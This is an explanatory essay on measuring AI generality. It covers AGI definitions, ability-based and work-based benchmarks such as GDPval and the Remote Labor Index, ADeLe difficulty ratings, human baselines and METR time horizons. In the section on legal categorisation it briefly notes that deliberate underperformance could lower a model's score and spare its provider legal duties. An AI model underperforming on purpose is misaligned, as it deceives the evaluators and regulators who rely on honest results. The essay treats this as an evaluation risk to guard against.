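A model can rate differently on speed and efficiency, even on one task. Suppose a model learns an unfamiliar programming language in ten minutes because its training data covered fifty others. It gets full credit for speed but much less under Chollet's definition, because the skill came largely from earlier experience.

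### Generality without intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that evaluators measure only generality, instead of trying to measure intelligence. The paper identifies three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a good system performs well across many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that a real quantity called intelligence produces the scores (realism). It accepts generality and rejects stability and realism.

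The paper defines generality as a model's average performance over tasks drawn from an environment *Q*, which specifies the possible tasks and how likely each one is. An evaluator can calculate this average without believing that intelligence is a real, hidden quantity, so the paper is right that generality doesn't depend on realism about intelligence.

The case against stability is weaker. It rests on a thought experiment in which three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who assumes generality trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The engineer who assumes stability trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. But the environment *Q* consists of exactly those three sports, so the engineer who assumes generality also works from a fixed list, but a complete one. Neither robot would be ready for a fourth sport, such as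 water polo. Generality as defined here replaces a fixed set of tasks with a fixed distribution of tasks, which is more flexible, but an evaluator still has to choose and defend it. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until someone states the family of tasks, their distribution, the measure of performance and the resources allowed.

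Dhar and colleagues then argue that an average isn't enough, because two models with the same average may fail on different tasks, one on the easiest and the other on the hardest. This is a good point, but it is also an objection to their own first definition. Their second definition uses a curve *ψ(h)*, the model's success rate at each level of difficulty *h*. They measure the curve's spread as *S*² = ∫(*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ(h)* d*h*, where *h̄* is the average difficulty weighted by success, and define generality as 1/*S*.

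Under this formula, a model's generality score can rise when the model gets worse at everything. If its success rate falls to a quarter of its former value at every level of difficulty, *h̄* stays the same and *S*² falls to a quarter, so *S* halves and the generality score doubles.

The paper also offers a theorem about the benefit of testing on many tasks. It concludes that with *n* tasks and *m* items in each, the error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). But the conclusion leaves out a term from the previous step of the proof, which is about 1/√*n* and represents error from the choice of tasks. Extra items can't reduce that error. With 100 tasks of 10,000 items each, and ignoring constants, the claimed error is 0.001, while the error from the choice of tasks is 0.1. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new kinds of task should therefore add more kinds, because extra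 items of the same kind soon stop helping.

So the argument doesn't prove that generality is the only assumption an evaluation needs, but its practical advice mostly still holds. Evaluators can report how well and how reliably a system performs over a stated range of tasks without using the word "intelligence".

### When the claim has a legal purpose

A regulator may need a yes-or-no answer about whether a model is general, while a researcher would be content with a profile of its abilities. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently do many different kinds of task. As a rough guide, an accompanying recital says that models with at least a billion parameters and trained in a certain way on large amounts of data should count.

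Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a test based on ability instead. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it isn't the Commission's position. From a list of 14 cognitive abilities they select four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
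- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The items come from a collection of more than 16,000, each rated for how much of each ability it demands. To measure reasoning, for example, the evaluator takes the items that demand a given level of reasoning, discards any that demand a higher level of another ability, and calculates the share the model gets right. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Burden and colleagues recommend calibrating the levels against human success rates, then combining the domain results with an average or a pass mark.

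Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers, and it largely determines which models pass. Of the 15 models in their table of averages, eight reach 3.5, four reach 4.0 and only OpenAI's o1 reaches 4.5. These counts are the same under three kinds of average. They say that 4.0 matches intuition because it admits models such as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o averages 3.90 in the table and would just miss. A 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek's R1 would pass with 4.13. As another option, they suggest requiring a pass in three of the four domains, so that weakness in one domain doesn't exempt an otherwise capable model.

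Companies usually want high scores, but when a test determines a model's legal category, a low score could spare them legal duties, so the evaluator has to guard against deliberate underperformance. Such a test only has to show whether a model clears a minimum, so even a result that puts the model in the right category may be nearly useless for comparing the best systems.

### One system, several verdicts

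Suppose evaluators list 100 kinds of cognitive task, ten in each of ten fields. A system at least matches the median skilled adult on every kind in seven fields, and beats all humans at three kinds of mathematics. In the other three fields, it does no better than an untrained person. Those fields consist mostly of long office tasks such as reconciling accounts, and they take up 60% of the paid hours people spend on the 100 kinds of task. The system also does worse on a new type of puzzle after thousands of practice rounds than people do after ten.

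| Definition | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, Emerging AGI if it means 90% | The share of tasks required, and whether learning new skills is compulsory |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.4 | Treating each field as one domain, and the median as success |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | Using paid hours as a guide to economic value |
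| Chollet | Weak on the puzzles, with no verdict from the other tasks | A record of prior knowledge and practice |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Not Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Failure to overtake people on the puzzles |
| Dhar and colleagues, using the average | 0.70 with equal weights, 0.40 weighted by paid hours | The chosen distribution of tasks, with each kind scored as pass or fail |
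| Burden and colleagues | Probably general-purpose | The threshold, and the omission of planning from the four domains |

Some of these verdicts would change if the evaluators divided the fields differently, even if the system stayed the same. If they merged five of its strong fields into one "technical" domain, the system would succeed in only three of six domains, no longer a majority, and would drop to G.3. If they knew the results before deciding how to divide the fields, they could choose the verdict.

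The evaluators therefore need to settle several things before the first test. Majumdar's four items are a good start: which tasks count, how much weight each gets, what counts as success, and how much time, money and outside help the system may use. If the evaluators plan to compare the system with people, they must say which group of people. If they plan to make a claim about learning, they must say what the system may study beforehand and how they will count its practice. To reach a verdict, they also need a pass mark, which they should choose by considering whether a false pass or a false fail would do more harm.

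A usable claim about breadth might be that, on at least 90 of these 100 kinds of task, the system matches the median person who does that work for a living, within the same working time and without human help. The imagined system clearly fails this test because it reaches that level on only 70. Its mathematical ability needs a separate claim, such as that, in three named areas, it solves problems no human has solved in the same time.

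## Choosing domains and tasks that cover the range of abilities

A claim about 100 kinds of task requires a list of them, and designers usually make that list in one of two ways. Some list people's mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and look for a test of each. Others list the work that people do and collect examples of it. The choice can greatly affect a model's score. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% on a test built from mental abilities and 1.7% on one built from freelance projects.

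### Sampling mental abilities

For more than a century, psychologists have given people large collections of mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges the results in a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as visual processing, each covering several narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give in person now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

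*A Definition of AGI* uses the theory to specify tests for AI in ten domains, each worth 10% of an overall AGI score. A score of 100% represents a person who is highly proficient in all ten. The table gives the scores from October 2025 for GPT-4 (from 2023) and GPT-5 (then new).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
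| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
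| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick out a shape after someone has rotated it | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The specification describes tasks and gives a few examples instead of providing a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. Evaluators can therefore keep the same definition while replacing questions that models have memorized. Two graders may arrive at different totals, a drawback the paper accepts.

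Weighting the ten domains equally favours breadth. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model gets no extra credit for formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. That is sensible in a test of breadth, but the weights within domains are harder to defend. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse quickly and accurately. The paper presents its weights as one reasonable choice among several.

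Testing abilities separately can expose weaknesses that a system usually works around. GPT-5 got no credit for storing long-term memories, yet it could appear to remember a long project if someone put all the notes back into its prompt each time. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions". It isn't obvious that a system should lose points for using them, since a forgetful person with a good diary may do the job well. The argument against them is that reloading everything takes a lot of computation and fails when a task builds up context over days or weeks. An evaluator can check whether the workaround fails by including tasks of that length.

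*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and suppressing habitual responses. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine the other eight.

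DeepMind's list has no separate domain for mathematics, which falls partly under reasoning and partly under problem solving. It also doesn't count speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues would still measure it. Social cognition gets a full domain, whereas *A Definition of AGI* spreads social skills over several. A system that is fast and good at mathematics but poor at social tasks would therefore look better under *A Definition of AGI* than under DeepMind's list, even though both draw on research on the human mind.

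Burnell and colleagues also set five rules for choosing tasks:

- Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness.
- The items should be private, so that models can't have trained on them.
- An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
- Difficulty should range from what people find easy to the limits of human ability, because AI systems fail some tasks that people find easy.
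- The tasks for each faculty should vary in format, for instance by mixing multiple choice with open answers and text with images.

The rule about targeting an ability is probably the hardest to follow. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. But many products include search, and testing them without it would mean testing a different system from the one people use. DeepMind prefers to test the whole system, including its tools, and to give the same tools to the people it is compared with. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

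The same paper finds useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. A test of metacognition might check whether a system that is 90% confident in its answers gets about 90% of them right. A test of attention might require the system to keep to the relevant facts in a long document full of distractions. A test of learning would require it to pick up a new skill and keep it. Many current systems learn only during training or within a single session. Social cognition includes cooperating, negotiating and working out what other people believe.

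Because of these gaps, a suite built from existing benchmarks will contain plenty of evidence about some faculties and very little about four of the ten. Anyone who averages the available scores tacitly assumes that the system does as well on the untested faculties as on the rest.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has drawn up a third list for comparing AI with human skills. Its nine indicators cover language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (including metacognition), knowledge and memory (including learning), handling objects, and intelligence in robots. This list covers physical skill much more fully than DeepMind's does, while *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves it out. The OECD calls the indicators a beta version and expects to revise them with AI researchers and psychologists.

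Each OECD indicator has five levels, each with a written description. At level 3 in social interaction, for example, a system can coordinate turn-taking at a junction, while at level 4 it can attract a waiter's attention or decide when to interrupt a group. The OECD put both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2. AIBO has a body and a basic identity, which GPT-4o lacks, but is worse at solving social problems. In problem solving, the OECD found that language models could handle problems in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve reliably. These ratings are now out of date, but they still show that a domain can be too broad for a single rating and that a designer may need to sample its parts separately.

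### Abilities missing from human lists

A list based on human psychology tends to omit abilities that no human has. Burnell and colleagues give as examples sensing distance with lasers and generating an image without drawing it. They do add "text perception" to their taxonomy, for language models' ability to take in text without seeing it, but they require only that a system understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. More recent systems have less familiar abilities. *Claude Fable 5.2*, from Anthropic, describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents (other AI agents working on parts of its task), an ability that standard intelligence tests don't measure.

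How much this omission matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. An evaluator can ignore laser sensing when testing whether a system matches people across the range of human abilities. Measuring everything a system can do requires extra domains, which the evaluator could find by looking at what people already use the system for. Abilities such as predicting protein shapes need their own specialist tests.

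Human tests may also overlook weaknesses that are rare in people. A clinician has little reason to ask an ordinary adult about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened. *A Definition of AGI* includes a question about it because language models often make up an answer. Avoiding made-up answers counts for 4% of the total score, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on this part. Designers who start from human tests should therefore add items based on known AI failures.

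It is also unclear how well scores on separate abilities predict performance on practical work. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that plans badly will struggle with long tasks. This seems likely, but they say researchers still have to establish such links. Evaluations that sample tasks from the practical work itself avoid this problem.

### Sampling work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used national economic statistics to choose the occupations in *GDPval*. They selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages among those that people do mostly on computers. To identify these occupations, they had GPT-4o label each task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its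 tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert takes seven hours on average to complete one. Other people on the project reviewed each task at least three times.

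Experts in the same occupation scored each model by comparing its product with the human one, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, the best model in 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, and graders rated 47.6% of its products at least as good as the expert's. These judgements are fairly noisy, with pairs of experts agreeing only 71% of the time. Graders could also sometimes guess the source from its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

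Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from individual freelance jobs. They took the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that didn't suit a standardized test, which left 43. They advertised in each category and bought 550 examples of past work from 358 freelancers, at an average of $41 per example. After review and some additions from elsewhere, the final benchmark has 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours, which raises the mean to 28.9 hours.

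An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

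Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was to be expected because almost everything failed in 2025. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the products at random would agree about 95% of the time. The follow-up checks are better evidence that the judgments were accurate. Mazeika and colleagues audited every product that passed, and when they rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects, they found none that an evaluator had wrongly failed.

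GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both released in October 2025, were designed to measure economically valuable work. The best model on GDPval equalled or beat the expert on nearly half the tasks, while no agent on the Remote Labor Index passed more than 2.5%. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer, but length may not be the main reason for the gap. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later analysed results from newer models and found that success did not fall as the human working time rose. The kind of work probably matters more. A model might take minutes to finish coding that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as things like writing, web search and administration, and they left content writing out of the Remote Labor Index because AI could already do much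 of it.

That exclusion lowers the automation rate, as a similar filter lowered the early scores on Humanity's Last Exam. It is a reasonable way to keep a test difficult, but it means the automation rate does not estimate the share of freelance work that AI can do.

How the tests are scored also helps explain the gap between GPT-5's 57% and its 1.7%. *A Definition of AGI* adds up credit for separate abilities, while a freelance project counts only if the whole product is acceptable. Suppose a project needs five abilities, and a system manages each well enough 60% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of such projects, compared with 44% if it managed each ability 85% of the time. Moderate gains in several abilities can therefore greatly increase the share of projects completed.

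### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in little over a year. The AI agent Manus led with 2.5% in October 2025, or about six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or nearly 100 projects.

Some of this increase came from better test conditions. In 2025, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* limited each agent to $30 per project. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and gave the agents more than 30 professional programs for tasks such as video editing and 3D modelling. It also raised the budget to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had a second agent criticize the work until that agent accepted it or the money ran out. Nobody has reported how much of the rise to 15.8% these changes explain. Most of the later gain came with a single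 model, since Anthropic's table gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

AI models' work has become harder to judge as it has improved. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge's pass rates were far too high, but it still ranked the models nearly correctly, so it could help track progress.

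### Work that is hard to package

Benchmark tasks need a clear brief and a finished product that can be judged quickly, which rules out some kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require contact with the client, such as tutoring, and those that require a team, such as project management. They also left out work with delayed results, such as improving a website's position in search results, and most legal work, because it contains personal information. GDPval similarly excludes tasks that depend on proprietary software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

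GDPval's requests also contain all the context a model needs, whereas employees often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the model did worse. So a high score on either benchmark could overstate how well a system would do in an ordinary job. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system could complete every project in their benchmark and still do worse than people at the kinds of work the benchmark leaves out.

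Coverage figures can hide such gaps. GDPval covers most of the work activities that O*NET lists for its 44 occupations, but Mazeika and colleagues object that even O*NET's most detailed activities include items as generic as "Read materials to determine needed actions". Nearly any office task would cover that item. The objection weakens GDPval's claim to breadth within each occupation, though GDPval still includes a wide range of occupations. Upwork's categories are more concrete, but they describe work that people buy from freelancers, which is unlikely to include work that depends on years of knowing a company's staff and customers.

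*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation meant to include more of the untidy parts of a job. It tested models on regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, at Epoch AI, the research organization where all three authors work. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the evaluators applied the standards they expect of human colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% on the rubric. The rubric gives credit for partly successful work, so this score doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the jobs. In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard for an employee.

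One organization's tasks are a narrow sample, and its standards may be unusually high. Still, those tasks are useful evidence about the parts of a job that larger benchmarks leave out. Any employer could run a similar test, and it would probably be more informative than GDPval for decisions about that employer's own work.

### Counting the same skill twice

A suite that includes every domain can still give misleading results if it has too many tests of one domain. Suppose a suite has ten tests, one per domain, and the evaluator measures breadth as the share of tests on which a system scores at least 70%. A system that scores 95% in mathematics, 85% in three other domains and 30% in the remaining six passes four of the ten tests, so its breadth is 40%.

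The evaluator then adds five more sets of competition mathematics problems, and the system scores 95% on each.

| | Original suite | With five more mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 4 of 10 | 9 of 15 |
| Apparent breadth | 40% | 60% |
| Average score | 53% | 67% |
| Domains passed | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The system hasn't changed, and the new tests provide no information about the other nine domains. A designer can easily over-represent one domain by accident. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and mathematics problems with a single numerical answer are among the easiest. A designer who collects whatever tests are available may well end up with many mathematics tests and none of negotiation.

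Combining the mathematics results into one domain score before measuring breadth keeps mathematics from counting too heavily. *A Definition of AGI* gives mathematics 10% of the total score, so extra mathematics tests can make that domain's score more precise but can't increase its share. Mathematics would again count too heavily if the designer treated arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus as five separate domains.

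Some near-duplicates are harder to spot than six sets of competition problems. Two tests with different names may require the same skills in the same format, so the designer has to read the items. It also helps to check whether the tests rank models in almost the same order. Similar rankings alone don't prove duplication, because a model that is better at mathematics may also be better at law.

A designer can use a list of abilities to find gaps in a sample of tasks. For the claim about 100 kinds of task, the designer could make a grid with a row for each kind and a column for each of DeepMind's ten faculties, then mark which faculties each kind requires. If the column for social cognition were almost empty, the sample would need more tasks like negotiating a contract or teaching a class. If few tasks required learning, the designer could add some that require the system to use what it learned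 the week before.

Some of these tasks will be too expensive to run or too hard to judge. The designer should list them as untested and still count them in the total. If the suite tests only 80 of the 100 kinds and the system passes 76, it has passed 95% of the kinds tested. But it has not yet met the claim's requirement of 90 out of 100, and whether it can depends on the 20 untested kinds.

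## Setting difficulty scales and human baselines

Percentage correct is the simplest way to report results on the chosen tasks, but it is a weak scale because it depends on the items as much as on the system. An evaluator can change any score by adding easier or harder items. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one. Even within one test, the average gives little indication of which items a model will get right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. That figure doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular question, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

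Percentage scores also stop at 100, so two systems that answer every item correctly get the same score, even if one would do much better on harder items. The effect of a one-point gain on the number of errors also depends on the starting score. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% cuts it by only 2%.

### Comparing a system with people

A human baseline makes a score easier to interpret, but the interpretation depends on which people the evaluator chooses. For example, a system that correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about tax law might outscore most members of the public but not most tax lawyers.

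| Comparison | Their score | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 30 | Far better than most people |
| Median tax adviser | 70 | Better than a typical professional |
| Adviser at the 90th percentile | 85 | Not yet an expert |
| Best adviser anyone could find | 97 | Well below the best person |

All four verdicts are accurate, and a company and its critics could each quote the one they prefer.

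Human scores also depend on the test conditions. If the median adviser scores 88 when allowed to consult the tax code, the system beats advisers working from memory but not advisers working as they normally do. A strict time limit would favour the system, which reads faster. People paid a flat fee may also give up on questions they would have solved for a bonus. Unless the evaluator reports the tools, time and pay, readers can't tell what level of human performance the system has beaten.

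*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes one baseline for all ten of DeepMind's faculties. Evaluators would test a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. The paper restricts the sample to this group because practical work draws on abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, often through formal education. Participants would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI system.

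For each faculty, the evaluator would then calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. In the resulting profile, a system might be at the 95th percentile in reasoning and the 20th in social cognition. The paper's own profiles all describe hypothetical systems. One system is below the median in some faculties and would probably struggle with some practical work, while another is above the median in all ten.

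A sample of the general public is a reasonable baseline for abilities that nearly everyone uses, such as attention or memory, but a poor one for rare skills. If one adult in 10,000 can do research in topology, a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. A system could beat everyone in the sample at topology and still be worse than every topologist. DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* avoids this problem by comparing a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its 99th percentile is much harder to reach than the newer paper's. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability, and that a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny. They also considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate.

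Percentiles in separate faculties are also easy to misread when combined. A system above the median in all ten faculties outperforms at least half the sample in each, but it may be a different half each time. The paper's description of such a system as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample is therefore true only of each faculty separately. If the ten abilities were unrelated, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would outperform only about one person in 1,024 on all ten. Human abilities tend to correlate, so the real share would be larger, though still below half.

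Comparing an AI system with other AI systems can't replace a human baseline. Hong found six models below Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmark results.

### Rating what each item demands

A human baseline shows which people a system outperforms, but not why it fails a particular item. Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in April 2026, to explain such failures. It rates how much of each ability an item requires, then uses the ratings to work out how much of each ability a model has.

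The ratings come from 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds. Five cover branches of knowledge, including everyday knowledge. The last two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and describes every level, with three example items.

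One of the paper's examples is a classic psychological test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This task may be level 4 for modelling other minds, because the answer depends on Sally's false belief, but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The rubrics for unusualness and length help separate ability from other causes of success and failure. A model may get a familiar item right because it has memorized the answer. An item can also be hard only because it contains many easy steps. A model that gets simple additions right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of items that require ten correct additions, even though these items require no more quantitative ability than a single addition. A separate rating, from 0 to 100%, records how hard the answer is to guess. A question with four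 options gets 75%.

Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. That produced nearly 290,000 ratings, far more than people could have supplied at a reasonable cost. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of items and then agreed on consensus ratings. The correlation between these and GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the rubrics. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as people would. It doesn't show that the rubrics divide up intelligence correctly, and Zhou and colleagues say that the ratings have no ground truth.

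### From ratings to an ability profile

ADeLe defines a model's ability as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, counting only items that demand no more of any other ability than of the one being measured. The evaluator finds this level by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates. Burden and colleagues' proposed test for the EU's AI Act defines ability the same way.

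Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences, based on the 3,785 items in which that knowledge was the dominant demand. It should succeed about half the time on items at level 4.3, more often at level 3 and less often at level 5.

The model answered 62% of those items correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if an evaluator repeated the 699 items at level 5 another 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%. Its success rate at each level and its estimated ability of 4.3 would stay the same. Ability estimated this way is therefore much less sensitive than accuracy to the mix of easy and hard items.

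The example is a little too favourable to ADeLe, because the extra items are copies. Someone who adds new level-5 items may choose them because leading models fail them, which would lower the success rate at level 5 and therefore the ability estimate. ADeLe corrects for having more hard items, but it can't correct for items that are harder than their ratings suggest.

ADeLe estimates each model's abilities from that model's results alone. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods, instead estimates ability and item difficulty together, based on which models succeed on which items. Those estimates depend on which models the evaluator includes, so adding a new one can change them. An ADeLe profile from 2025 should be comparable with one from 2027 if evaluators apply the rubrics in the same way.

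The profile can then explain a failure. In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item demands levels (0, 4, 1, 0). The model exceeds the demands on the first, third and fourth abilities, but the item demands level 4 of the second and the model has only level 2. The profile therefore predicts that the model will fail because its second ability is too low.

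The model would probably fail this item because its surplus in the third ability can't make up for its shortfall in the second. Comparing averages would wrongly predict an easy success, since the model's abilities average 2.25 and the item's demands average 1.25. Raising the second ability to 4 would give the model roughly even odds, because an ability is defined as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time.

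### Predicting results on new tasks

To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a small statistical model, called an assessor, for each language model. The assessor estimates the language model's chance of success on an item from the item's 18 demand ratings and its guessing rating. According to Microsoft, the method was right about 88% of the time on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

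An accuracy of 88% is hard to judge on its own, because if a model gets 80% of items right, predicting success every time is already 80% accurate. Comparing ADeLe with rival methods is more informative. One rival also trained an assessor, but on embeddings, which represent each item's text as a list of numbers. Another fine-tuned a language model to predict the results. On items similar to the training items, ADeLe separated successes from failures about as well as the best rivals, and its probabilities were considerably more accurate. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, it was substantially better overall. This is strong evidence for the method, because evaluators most need predictions for unfamiliar tasks.

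The ratings also show that many benchmarks test abilities their designers don't name. A test of logical reasoning may depend heavily on specialist knowledge or metacognition. TempReason and TruthQuest each target a single domain, but their items often make high demands in others. Some benchmarks also cover too narrow a range of difficulty. TimeQA and Date Arithmetic make low demands throughout, so they can't show where a strong model's ability ends. These problems help explain why one study can find that language models reason well and another that they reason badly, when both are labelled tests of "reasoning".

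The specific profiles are now mostly of historical interest because newer models have long since overtaken the 15 tested, which include versions of Llama, OpenAI's o1 and small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Among those 15, knowledge depended mainly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, abstraction and social understanding. An evaluator could still apply the method to today's models.

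Most items in the collection make no demand on spatial reasoning or social understanding, so measuring those abilities well would require new items. The top difficulty category, 5+, is also very wide. If a model gets most of those items right, its ability lies somewhere above the range of the test, and the fitted curve gives only a rough estimate of it. The scale has no upper limit, and Zhou and colleagues say that evaluators could add items at levels 7 or 8 without much effect on older models' scores.

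### Difficulty in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

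*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks, and estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months.

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For most tasks, the difficulty is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a difficulty of two hours. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task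 difficulty.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are mainly technical and self-contained, with results that a computer can check, so the horizon doesn't show that a model can do every 27-hour office task. The human testers are new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

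Long tasks must also be hard to divide. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A better example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault.

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. METR (2026) estimates in a March technical note that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody had completed a task, a researcher usually estimated the time, and those estimates were less accurate. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, according to its January release notes (2026).

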